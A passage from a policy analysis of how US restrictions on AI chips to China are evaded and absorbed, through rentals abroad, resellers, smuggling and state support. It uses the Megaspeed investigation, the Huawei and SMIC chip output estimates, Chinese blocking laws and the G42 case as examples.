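If the spare capacity is the larger of the two, the developer loses only money. The remaining providers know it is in a hurry, so it will probably pay more than before:

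extra cost = capacity replaced × (new price − old price)

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100 chips from four operators for the 146-day training run in the earlier example. Operator A supplies 4,000 chips, B 3,000, C 2,000 and D 1,000. B and C also have 1,500 idle chips each, and D has 1,000.

| Blocked operators | Chips they supplied | Spare chips elsewhere | Chips the developer has left | Length of the run |
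|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 146 days |
| A and B | 7,000 | 2,500 | 5,500 | 266 days |
| A, B and C | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 years |
| A, B and C, but a new operator offers 5,000 chips | 9,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 209 days |

Blocking A doesn't delay the developer. If the replacement chips rent for $3 an hour and the old ones for $2, the developer pays about $14 million more on a bill of $70 million. Blocking B and C as well makes the run five times as long. Each operator the sender blocks adds to the chips the developer has to replace and removes spare chips it could have used instead.

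The new operator in the last row undoes most of the damage to the developer. But it has to find a building, power and above all chips, and the developer is short of capacity until it does. A sender that controls the supply of chips can therefore stop new operators from starting up, instead of having to find and block each one.

### Renting abroad

Chinese developers have replaced chips they could not import mainly by renting them elsewhere in Asia. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was getting access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, had bought the chips for about $100 million from Aivres, an American affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur. The chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) is about seven times the limit BIS set a year later.

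ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly went much further. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that the provider Aolani Cloud was deploying about 36,000 B200 chips for ByteDance in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At 40 percent utilization, that many B200s could finish the 146-day run in about 18 days. The committee also cites a report that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are in Japan.

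Before the ByteDance deal, Aolani's hardware was worth only about $100 million. A sender that counted the idle chips in Malaysia would have missed almost all the capacity ByteDance was about to get, because a customer with enough money can have a provider buy chips for it.

Lawyers and providers generally considered such rentals lawful at the time. However, BIS now interprets its 2023 rule as including a 50 percent test, which could apply to a site built mainly for ByteDance or INF Tech. The November 2026 rule requires a license for deals of this size.

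### Buying through resellers

In 2024 Reuters searched Chinese public tenders and found at least 11 organizations that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as their provider but bought from Chinese intermediaries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*, Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens of access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud through a local supplier.

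These are small purchases. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, $28,000 would rent eight H100s for about five weeks, while the 146-day run needs 5,000 times as many chip-hours. In a much larger tender, a research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought 500 servers with eight A100s each, equivalent to roughly 1,260 H100s. A company in Hefei supplied them in April 2024, but Reuters could not identify the cloud provider behind it. BIS put the university on the Entity List the following month over its quantum computing research.

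Tenders cover public institutions, so they reveal little about private developers, who have more money and do not publish what they buy. The AWS and Azure purchases were lawful at the time.

### Diverted hardware and domestic chips

Exporting restricted chips to China without a license is illegal under US law, and prosecutors have brought several cases. In August 2025 they charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through ALX Solutions. In a June 2026 letter, members of the Senate Banking Committee cited the indictment of three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, for conspiring to export about $510 million worth of servers to China. At about $34,000 per chip, that would buy about 15,000 chips.

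In February 2025, Singapore arrested nine people and charged three of them with fraud in a case reportedly tied to chip smuggling (Lim, 2025). It charged them with fraud because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls and acts only when someone breaks its own laws, for example by lying to a supplier or to customs.

Nobody knows how many chips have been diverted in total, and prosecutions give only a minimum. The New York Times reported expert estimates that smugglers may have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

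Chinese chips are the remaining replacement, and the only one that needs no foreign seller. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The House committee regards Huawei's 910C as comparable to Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. On that basis, the 36,000 B200s reportedly meant for ByteDance in Malaysia would have about 40 percent of the computing power of Huawei's maximum output. Chinese companies mostly use domestic chips to answer users' requests and train their best models on Nvidia's.

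Chinese law allows developers to use Huawei's chips, but BIS warned in May 2025 that doing so could break US export rules because the chips probably depend on American technology. Some of the chips contain parts made abroad. According to the committee, TSMC made nearly three million components for the Chinese designer Sophgo that ended up with Huawei, although Sophgo has denied doing business with the company. Government money is helping to expand domestic production, but the shortage remains.

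A developer that loses one of these routes can spend more on another. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect that tighter cloud rules would push some companies toward buying hardware, smuggling or non-American providers. They also expect demand for American cloud computing to fall if China can import more H200s. They cite an estimate that the January 2026 licensing policy could let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year. If Chinese developers bought close to that number, a ban on overseas rentals would restrict them much less than the rental figures suggest.

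### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-documented example of a new operator that grew faster than the government could act. It split off from a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in 2023. According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), its business filings show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million.

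The company rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to customers including Alibaba. Thairath Online, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a New York Times investigation reposted by World Trade Scanner, found that a Malaysian subsidiary had quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth, most of it from Inspur's American arm.

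As most companies then understood the rules, Megaspeed could rent chips to Alibaba in Malaysia but could not send them to China. American officials suspected it had sent some there, because its imports seemed too large for its known data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Chips in storage or at undisclosed sites could also explain the mismatch. The US government has not published proof that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and the company says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

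#### From the inquiry to the blacklist

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. The two departments gave this account in a joint statement in November 2026, and Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that they announced no charges against the company.

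Nvidia calls its ban on Megaspeed voluntary. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia told the Financial Times that the government had neither listed Megaspeed nor sent an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell a seller that it needs a license for a particular customer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 and asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server makers, so its ban works only if they follow it too.

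Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had made false statements when buying servers. They gave her a stern warning for misleading them about her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from entering the country, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed. Malaysia is investigating whether some of the chips left the country. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips, and its trade ministry says it never issued one to Megaspeed's subsidiary, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

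The case became a political scandal in November 2026. American officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which calls the accusation groundless. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion about it, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not blacklisted Megaspeed.

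On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its first additions since October 2025 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies diverting restricted chips. The listing does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has.

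#### Congress and the courts

On December 1, Jensen Huang told two House committees in a closed session that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export rules, and he did not attribute the smuggling to Megaspeed specifically.

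The Senate committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans public hearings after his party takes control of the House in January 2027, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). An Nvidia shareholder has sued the company's officers and directors over statements about Megaspeed. By early December prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed itself.

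### Why specialists are harder to threaten

A large cloud company has a strong reason to drop a few doubtful customers, because keeping them would put the rest of its business at risk. After Reuters asked about the Chinese tenders in 2024, AWS removed or changed some promotional posts on its Chinese-language pages, although nobody had accused it of breaking the law. A specialist that serves mainly restricted customers would lose most of its income if it dropped them.

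Suppose that a provider loses its whole business if the sender punishes it, and that it cares only about expected revenue. It will then drop its restricted customers only when

chance of punishment > share of revenue from restricted customers

A cloud company that earns $270 million of its $100 billion revenue from restricted customers drops them once the chance of punishment exceeds 0.27 percent, while a specialist that earns the same amount from them out of $300 million in revenue keeps them until the chance exceeds 90 percent. The small Chinese banks that took on Russian customers in 2024 were in much the same position as the specialist.

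An Entity List penalty is weaker than the one in this example because the specialist can keep renting out the chips it already has. Its owners may be content to earn back their investment and then close the company. Its managers might fear a criminal case more than a listing, but the government needs evidence, and usually another country's help, to bring one.

A sender can also put pressure on the companies a specialist depends on, if those companies have more to lose than the specialist does. Megaspeed rented space from a data center company owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital. The landlord removed Megaspeed as a tenant in 2026, well before the blacklisting. At the time, the landlord was trying to raise about $6 billion to expand in Thailand and to increase a loan for its Malaysian business to at least $5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. It had reason to worry about how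 lenders would view a tenant suspected of smuggling. Megaspeed still owned its chips but would have had to find somewhere else to run them.

### Inspectors and the time they need

BIS conducts end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be and are being used for the declared purpose. The host government has to allow the visit. According to a complaint in a House letter quoted by the Select Committee, visits in China can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors.

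The agency has few people for this work. In 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Checking every chip at a company like Megaspeed would take one person months, but an officer can check a random sample instead. If a tenth of the chips were missing, a sample of 50 would include at least one missing chip 99.5 percent of the time. A small staff can therefore detect large-scale diversion at a site it is allowed to enter, though it cannot visit many sites.

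The shortage of inspectors does not fully explain the delay in listing Megaspeed. BIS inspected the company in June 2025 and listed it 17 months later, enough time for three 146-day training runs. Bessent said that four agencies had wanted it listed for months and that the decision lay with Commerce. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

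Prosecutors have been more active in other cases. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. These prosecutions may deter other smugglers, but the chips have usually been in use for months by the time a case reaches court.

Under the November 2026 rule, a seller must find out who uses a data center whether or not BIS is investigating. If this requirement had applied in 2024, when Megaspeed's assets grew ninetyfold, Nvidia and its distributors would have had to ask who the customers were before delivering most of the chips.

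## When a government backs the target

Replacing a blocked supplier costs a developer money, but its government may be willing to pay. The government can cover a sanctioned firm's losses, buy its products or help it find other suppliers. A government that does this is a state backer, and using public resources to protect the firm is called shielding. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017) worked out when a government would shield a firm and then looked for signs that Russia had done so.

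### Who bears the loss

In Ahn and Ludema's model, a sanction cuts a firm off from some of its foreign inputs, which raises its cost of production. The increase depends on how easily the firm can use other inputs instead:

unit cost = (share of inputs still available)^(1/(1 − ξ))

The parameter ξ, which is greater than 1, is higher when inputs are easier to substitute. If a sanction cuts off a fifth of a firm's inputs, the firm's unit cost rises by about 12 percent when ξ is 3, but by 56 percent when ξ is 1.5.

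The government then offers to buy some of the firm's output. If it needs the firm badly enough, it can credibly threaten to nationalize it, which leaves the firm with no bargaining power. The government takes the firm's profits in good times and covers its losses in bad ones, including those from sanctions. A less important firm keeps its own profits but bears the loss of private sales, and it may close.

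In this model, shielding protects a firm's income but doesn't restore its output, because production is still more expensive. If customers buy about 2 percent less for each 1 percent rise in price, the firm whose costs rose by 12 percent produces 20 percent less, no matter who covers the loss. A government might therefore keep an AI developer solvent while the developer still trains less than it would have without sanctions.

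Ahn and Ludema tested the model on the sanctions against Russia that they had also studied in *Measuring Smartness*, using data on about 80,900 firms from 2012 to 2016. These included 545 firms that were sanctioned or linked to sanctioned people, and 2,392 of their subsidiaries. They compared these companies with unsanctioned firms in the same country, industry and year, so that the fall in oil prices would not distort the results. To identify "strategic" firms that Russia would want to protect, they combined three official Russian lists.

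Converted from the study's logarithmic estimates, the effects relative to unsanctioned firms were:

| | Other sanctioned firms | Strategic sanctioned firms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −27% | −1% |
| Assets | −51% | −32% |
| Employees | −35% | −20% |

The pattern fits the model. Strategic firms lost almost no revenue, but their staff numbers, the study's proxy for output, still fell.

These results call for caution because only 40 of the sanctioned firms were strategic, and the difference in employees is only weakly significant. Ahn and Ludema say the official lists predate the sanctions, but they used versions from 2015, so Russia may have added some firms because it had already decided to protect them. They also did not observe most of the aid. Strategic firms may have done better partly because Russia was buying more weapons anyway.

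The cost to Russia is even less certain. Ahn and Ludema put the cost of replacing the strategic firms' lost revenue at $13 billion or more. Five years later, in a presentation also titled *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn (2022) estimated that these firms would have lost another $77 billion without shielding. He added this to an estimated $95 billion in actual losses, for a total equal to 7.5 percent of Russia's 2013 GDP. He calls the method behind the $95 billion naive, and the $77 billion is an estimate of avoided losses, not spending recorded in Russia's budget.

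The study still supports the conclusion that shielding reduces a sanction's harm to the firm and moves some of the cost to the state, which can pass it on to taxpayers. Ahn and Ludema argue that the firms a government will protect are therefore good targets if the sender wants to put pressure on that government. But Russia kept Crimea despite the cost. A sender that mainly wants to stop a developer from training a model gains little from imposing costs that the developer's government can easily pay.

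### Money, guaranteed customers and public computing power

A month after the first sanctions, Russia gave the sanctioned Bank Rossiya the sole contract to handle payments in its $36 billion wholesale electricity market. VTB, a much larger bank, asked for $5.4 billion in state capital. Other firms received loan guarantees or tax breaks.

China uses similar methods to support its AI industry. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told new data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, which guarantees customers for companies such as Huawei. Some local governments also cut electricity bills for data centers that use Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times. This makes up for one of the chips' main disadvantages, their higher power use for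 the same work.

A government can also provide computing power directly. China's state-owned telecom companies run large data centers, and several cities give developers vouchers toward the cost of renting chips. In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in such vouchers, about three times Zhipu's entire revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of that year. A single city could therefore have replaced that revenue, but a shortage of chips is harder to make up for with money.

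### Huawei and SMIC since 2019

Huawei shows how far a company can go in replacing foreign suppliers with its government's help. In 2020, BIS cut Huawei off from TSMC, which had made its best processors. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which BIS put on the Entity List that December. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits, because the Dutch government does not let ASML, their only maker, sell them to China. SMIC has to print the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects.

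In August 2023 Huawei nevertheless released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. It has since shipped more than 100 million such processors, and in 2025 it sold more smartphones in China than any other company, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*. Its 2024 revenue was only about 3 percent below its 2020 peak. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in 2023 that Huawei was receiving $30 billion in state support for chipmaking.

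The recovery in AI chips is much less complete. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. After adjusting for performance, Epoch puts Huawei's production at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

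Huawei's chip sales are closer to Nvidia's inside China than worldwide, because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 678,000 to Chinese customers. Huawei says it now sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has independently verified this.

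#### Foreign parts inside Chinese chips

Much of Huawei's earlier production depended on foreign parts. The research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, and found Korean memory and processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) made by TSMC. Huawei had reportedly stockpiled nearly 3 million such dies through Sophgo before TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo over a diverted die, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*.

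Each 910C contains two of these dies, so the stockpile was enough for nearly 1.5 million chips. That may explain why Epoch estimates Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 chips, although American officials thought it could make at most 200,000. Blocking Sophgo stopped further deliveries, but by then Huawei had enough dies for more than a year.

Memory is now the tighter limit. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch estimates where Huawei's memory comes from in 2026:

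| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. It estimates that by 2028 Huawei could use Chinese HBM alone to make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only about 11 percent.

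Estimates vary more for how many processor dies SMIC could make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that if SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates that only around 20 percent of the chips from SMIC's newer processes work, and sees little room for expansion because SMIC has trouble importing equipment and spare parts. SMIC also has to supply phone makers and Huawei's competitors. If memory remains the main limit, more processor dies would not increase AI chip output much.

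SMIC has continued to improve. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a recent Huawei phone processor packs in more transistors but is still significantly less efficient than foreign ones. Epoch expects Huawei's AI chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Software is another problem. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for a new model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia's.

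American controls may also have helped SMIC by sending it customers. Its profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* argues that the controls sped up China's move to its own chips. Global Times is a state newspaper, but the argument is plausible because Chinese developers have more reason to put up with Huawei's software when they cannot easily buy Nvidia's chips. Still, China started its national chip fund in 2014, five years before BIS listed Huawei, so it would probably have built up the industry anyway, but more slowly.

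### Laws against obeying a foreign sanction

A government that backs the target can also forbid intermediaries to comply with the sanctions. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 prohibits any organization or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. Solicitors Journal's *China's counter-sanctions regime reshapes lender risk* reports that the government added more detailed enforcement rules in March 2025.

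Two months later, China applied the law to AI chips. After BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who enforced or helped enforce the warning might be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A data center company with business in both countries could therefore risk an American penalty if it used the chips and a Chinese penalty if it refused them because of the warning.

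In October 2025 China also blacklisted TechInsights, days after reports that it had found foreign parts in Huawei's AI chips. The listing barred organizations and people in China from giving it information. Such a penalty can make it harder to find out how a target gets around a sanction.

China issued its first formal blocking order on May 2, 2026. The order barred people and companies from complying with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries, which the United States accused of buying Iranian oil, according to Mehr News Agency's *China bans enforcement of U.S. oil sanctions* (2026). Under a new regulation, Decree 835, the justice ministry can declare a foreign law, sanction or investigation improper, which can make complying with it illegal. Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026) reports that in August the ministries of justice and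 commerce used these powers against a European Commission investigation of a Chinese online retailer.

#### What Chinese courts have done

Two maritime cases show what can happen to a company caught between the two legal systems. In the first, the United States sanctioned a Chinese contractor after it had finished work on an oil production vessel for a European company. The European company then withheld payment and stopped communicating. A court in Nanjing accepted the contractor's lawsuit even though the contract called for arbitration. The parties settled, and the contractor recovered the full amount through payments arranged to satisfy both American and Chinese law.

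In the second case, a Singaporean shipping company loaded a Hong Kong company's electronics in Shanghai but refused to issue a bill of lading, the document that proves receipt of the cargo, because the customer was on a foreign sanctions list. The dispute went to a maritime court in Shanghai. China's Supreme People's Court has added both cases to its official database to guide lower courts.

According to Casares-Lauritsen's *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives*, a Chinese court ruled in 2026 that complying with a foreign measure does not excuse a breach of contract. He argues that companies are most exposed to civil suits when they do more than foreign law clearly requires and have assets, operations or staff that China can reach. Retaliation by the Chinese government is harder to predict because it depends on how politically sensitive the case is.

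Over-compliance is therefore especially risky under Chinese law. The earlier calculation of when a provider refuses a class of customers needs another term:

expected penalty for serving > profit + expected cost of refusing

In that example, the provider expected each customer to bring $3 million in American penalties and only $2 million in profit, so it refused them all. Now suppose each refused customer has a 20 percent chance of winning $10 million from the provider in a Chinese court. Refusing a customer then costs the provider an expected $2 million in court awards plus $2 million in lost profit. This $4 million total exceeds the $3 million in expected American penalties, so the provider keeps serving these customers.

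The result is different if the provider knows that a customer is prohibited. If the chance of detection is 30 percent and the penalty is $200 million, the provider expects to lose $60 million by serving that customer, far more than a Chinese lawsuit would cost. A blocking law may protect lawful Chinese customers from over-compliance but do little for the sanctioned developer. A provider with no assets or business in China may also ignore the law, and even European companies disregarded the EU's own blocking law when they left Iran.

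Chinese law can also hinder the ownership checks that BIS's remote-access rule calls for. Casares-Lauritsen points out that companies can be liable for giving evidence to foreign authorities or collecting supply-chain data in China. A Chinese shareholder might cite these laws to avoid answering, whether or not they apply, but the data center might then not get its chips.

### The bargain over rare earths

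A backer can also pressure the sender into withdrawing a measure. The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. Ten days later, China announced new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. Some of the controls would have required a Chinese license even for foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. President Trump threatened additional tariffs of 100 percent, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its new controls, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains.

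A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, showed both sides what damage to expect. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule covered Nexperia too. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia the day after the rule took effect, citing concerns about the company's management. China then banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of them. China began granting exemptions after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention in November.

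China's bargain freed all listed companies from the Affiliates Rule at once, at least temporarily, and spared them from selling off their subsidiaries one by one to escape it. BIS can reinstate the rule without further notice, so China has to keep its own controls suspended to keep the benefit.

The truce did not protect every target. The United States issued the remote-access rule and blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, while the truce was still in force. But BIS had not added any companies to the Entity List for more than a year before that, and concern about the truce may have been one reason.

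China also continued to retaliate against individual companies. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American firms and excluded 46 from government procurement. Tao and Qi (2026), in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*, quote an expert who called these measures a response to American blacklisting of Chinese companies. The ten include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to reduce America's dependence on China. Their success would weaken China's bargaining position.

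The United States also backs companies to reduce its reliance on Chinese products. In 2025 the Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, guaranteed it a minimum price and promised to buy all the magnets from a planned factory for ten years. China is supporting Huawei and SMIC to reduce its reliance on American products for much the same reason. How long the bargain lasts may depend on which country replaces the other's products first.

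### Countries that profit from the trade

Third countries can help a target without caring whether it succeeds. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes governments that support a target for political reasons from countries whose companies trade with it for profit. The Soviet Union gave Cuba very generous aid for political reasons, but the aid ended when the Soviet Union collapsed. Trade for profit can last longer because it pays for itself.

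Early studied American sanctions since 1950 and found that both kinds of help make sanctions less likely to succeed. He also found that American allies and partners often profited from sanctioned trade. These countries have large commercial networks, and the United States is reluctant to punish countries it needs for other purposes. One of his main cases is the United Arab Emirates, an American security partner whose traders in Dubai supplied Iran with goods it could not buy directly.

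Malaysia has a similar interest in renting computing power to Chinese developers, which brings in investment and tax revenue. Its government has said it recognizes only United Nations sanctions. But it depends on American chips too. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would build a national AI system with 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. In July, shortly after Bloomberg reported that the United States was considering limits on chip sales to Malaysia, the government began requiring permits to export American AI chips.

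The permits were aimed at smuggling and did not restrict rentals, so Malaysia could cooperate with the United States while its data centers kept their Chinese customers. This may be why the United States later made the supply of chips depend on who rents them, instead of relying on Malaysia to restrict rentals.

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

The Emirates handled AI differently from trade with Iran. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. American officials worried that advanced chips or knowledge might reach China through G42.

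In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42's investment fund sold its stakes in Chinese companies, though another Abu Dhabi investment firm connected to Tahnoon reportedly took over some of them. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and got a seat on its board. The US and UAE governments supported the agreement, which included security commitments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

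Along with the offer, G42 faced the threat of export restrictions. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to consider imposing them. But G42 had announced its break with Chinese hardware a month earlier, and the promise of American chips gave the company a reason to follow through.

Abu Dhabi could compensate G42 for almost any financial loss, but it could not buy comparable chips from China. Even in 2026, Huawei had no plans for large exports because it could not meet demand at home. The United States could therefore offer G42 chips that Abu Dhabi could not replace. A similar offer to Moonshot or Zhipu would be much harder to make, because China wants its developers to become independent of American suppliers and the United States does not want them to catch up.

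### What a backer's money can buy

Ahn quotes a comparison by the economist Thomas Schelling in which one side buys a bullet and the other buys a bulletproof vest. The bullet is a waste of money if the vest is cheap and a good investment if the vest is expensive. For AI, it also matters whether the government backing the target can get enough of what it needs to protect the target.

At equal utilization, about 20,000 Ascend 950DTs could replace the 10,000 H100s that the earlier run needs for 146 days. At Epoch's assumed price of $20,000 each, they would cost $400 million. If the H100s cost $25,000 each, or $250 million in total, the backer would have to pay an extra $150 million, plus more for electricity. The $150 million is about 0.3 percent of the money in the latest phase of China's chip fund, and the 20,000 chips are about 6 percent of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to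 make in 2026. If Huawei's software works well enough, a determined backer can make the measure nearly futile for a single developer with a run of this size.

A run ten times as large would need 200,000 chips, or more than 60 percent of the year's supply. China could still afford the extra $1.5 billion, but most of Huawei's other customers would have to wait. If the software achieved only half the utilization, the run would need 400,000 chips, more than Huawei is expected to make. China could then decide which developer gets the chips, but no subsidy would give every developer enough that year.

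Spending on new factories can relax this limit, but only after several years. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its output in 2026. That would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But it would be enough for many training runs that Chinese developers cannot do on domestic chips today, and the United States could no longer stop those runs by withholding Nvidia chips.

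## Whether AI developers have been slowed

An AI developer slowed by pressure on its suppliers can be expected to release its models later, train smaller or weaker ones, pay more for computing power or fall further behind its strongest competitors. But all of these also happen without sanctions. A release may slip because a training run failed, and a developer may train a smaller model because it has found a better method. Chip prices rise when the whole industry is short of chips. American developers might pull ahead because they have more money. Proving that sanctions were the cause would require a comparable group of Chinese developers outside the restrictions, and none has existed since October 2022.

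China's own policies make the cause harder to identify. Officials required state-funded data centers to use Chinese AI chips and told laboratories to run their finished models on those chips, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that Beijing had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which could bring in more than 400,000 chips. Yet in August Nvidia said that its revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that a million H200s would raise the computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250 percent compared with using domestic chips alone. Beijing may therefore have chosen part of the shortage, though it would have had less reason to do so if the United States had never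 restricted chips.

### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually count in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part study from a newsletter on Chinese technology, put China's total at about 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. In the first part, Aqib Zakaria added up four sources of chips:

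| Source | Estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

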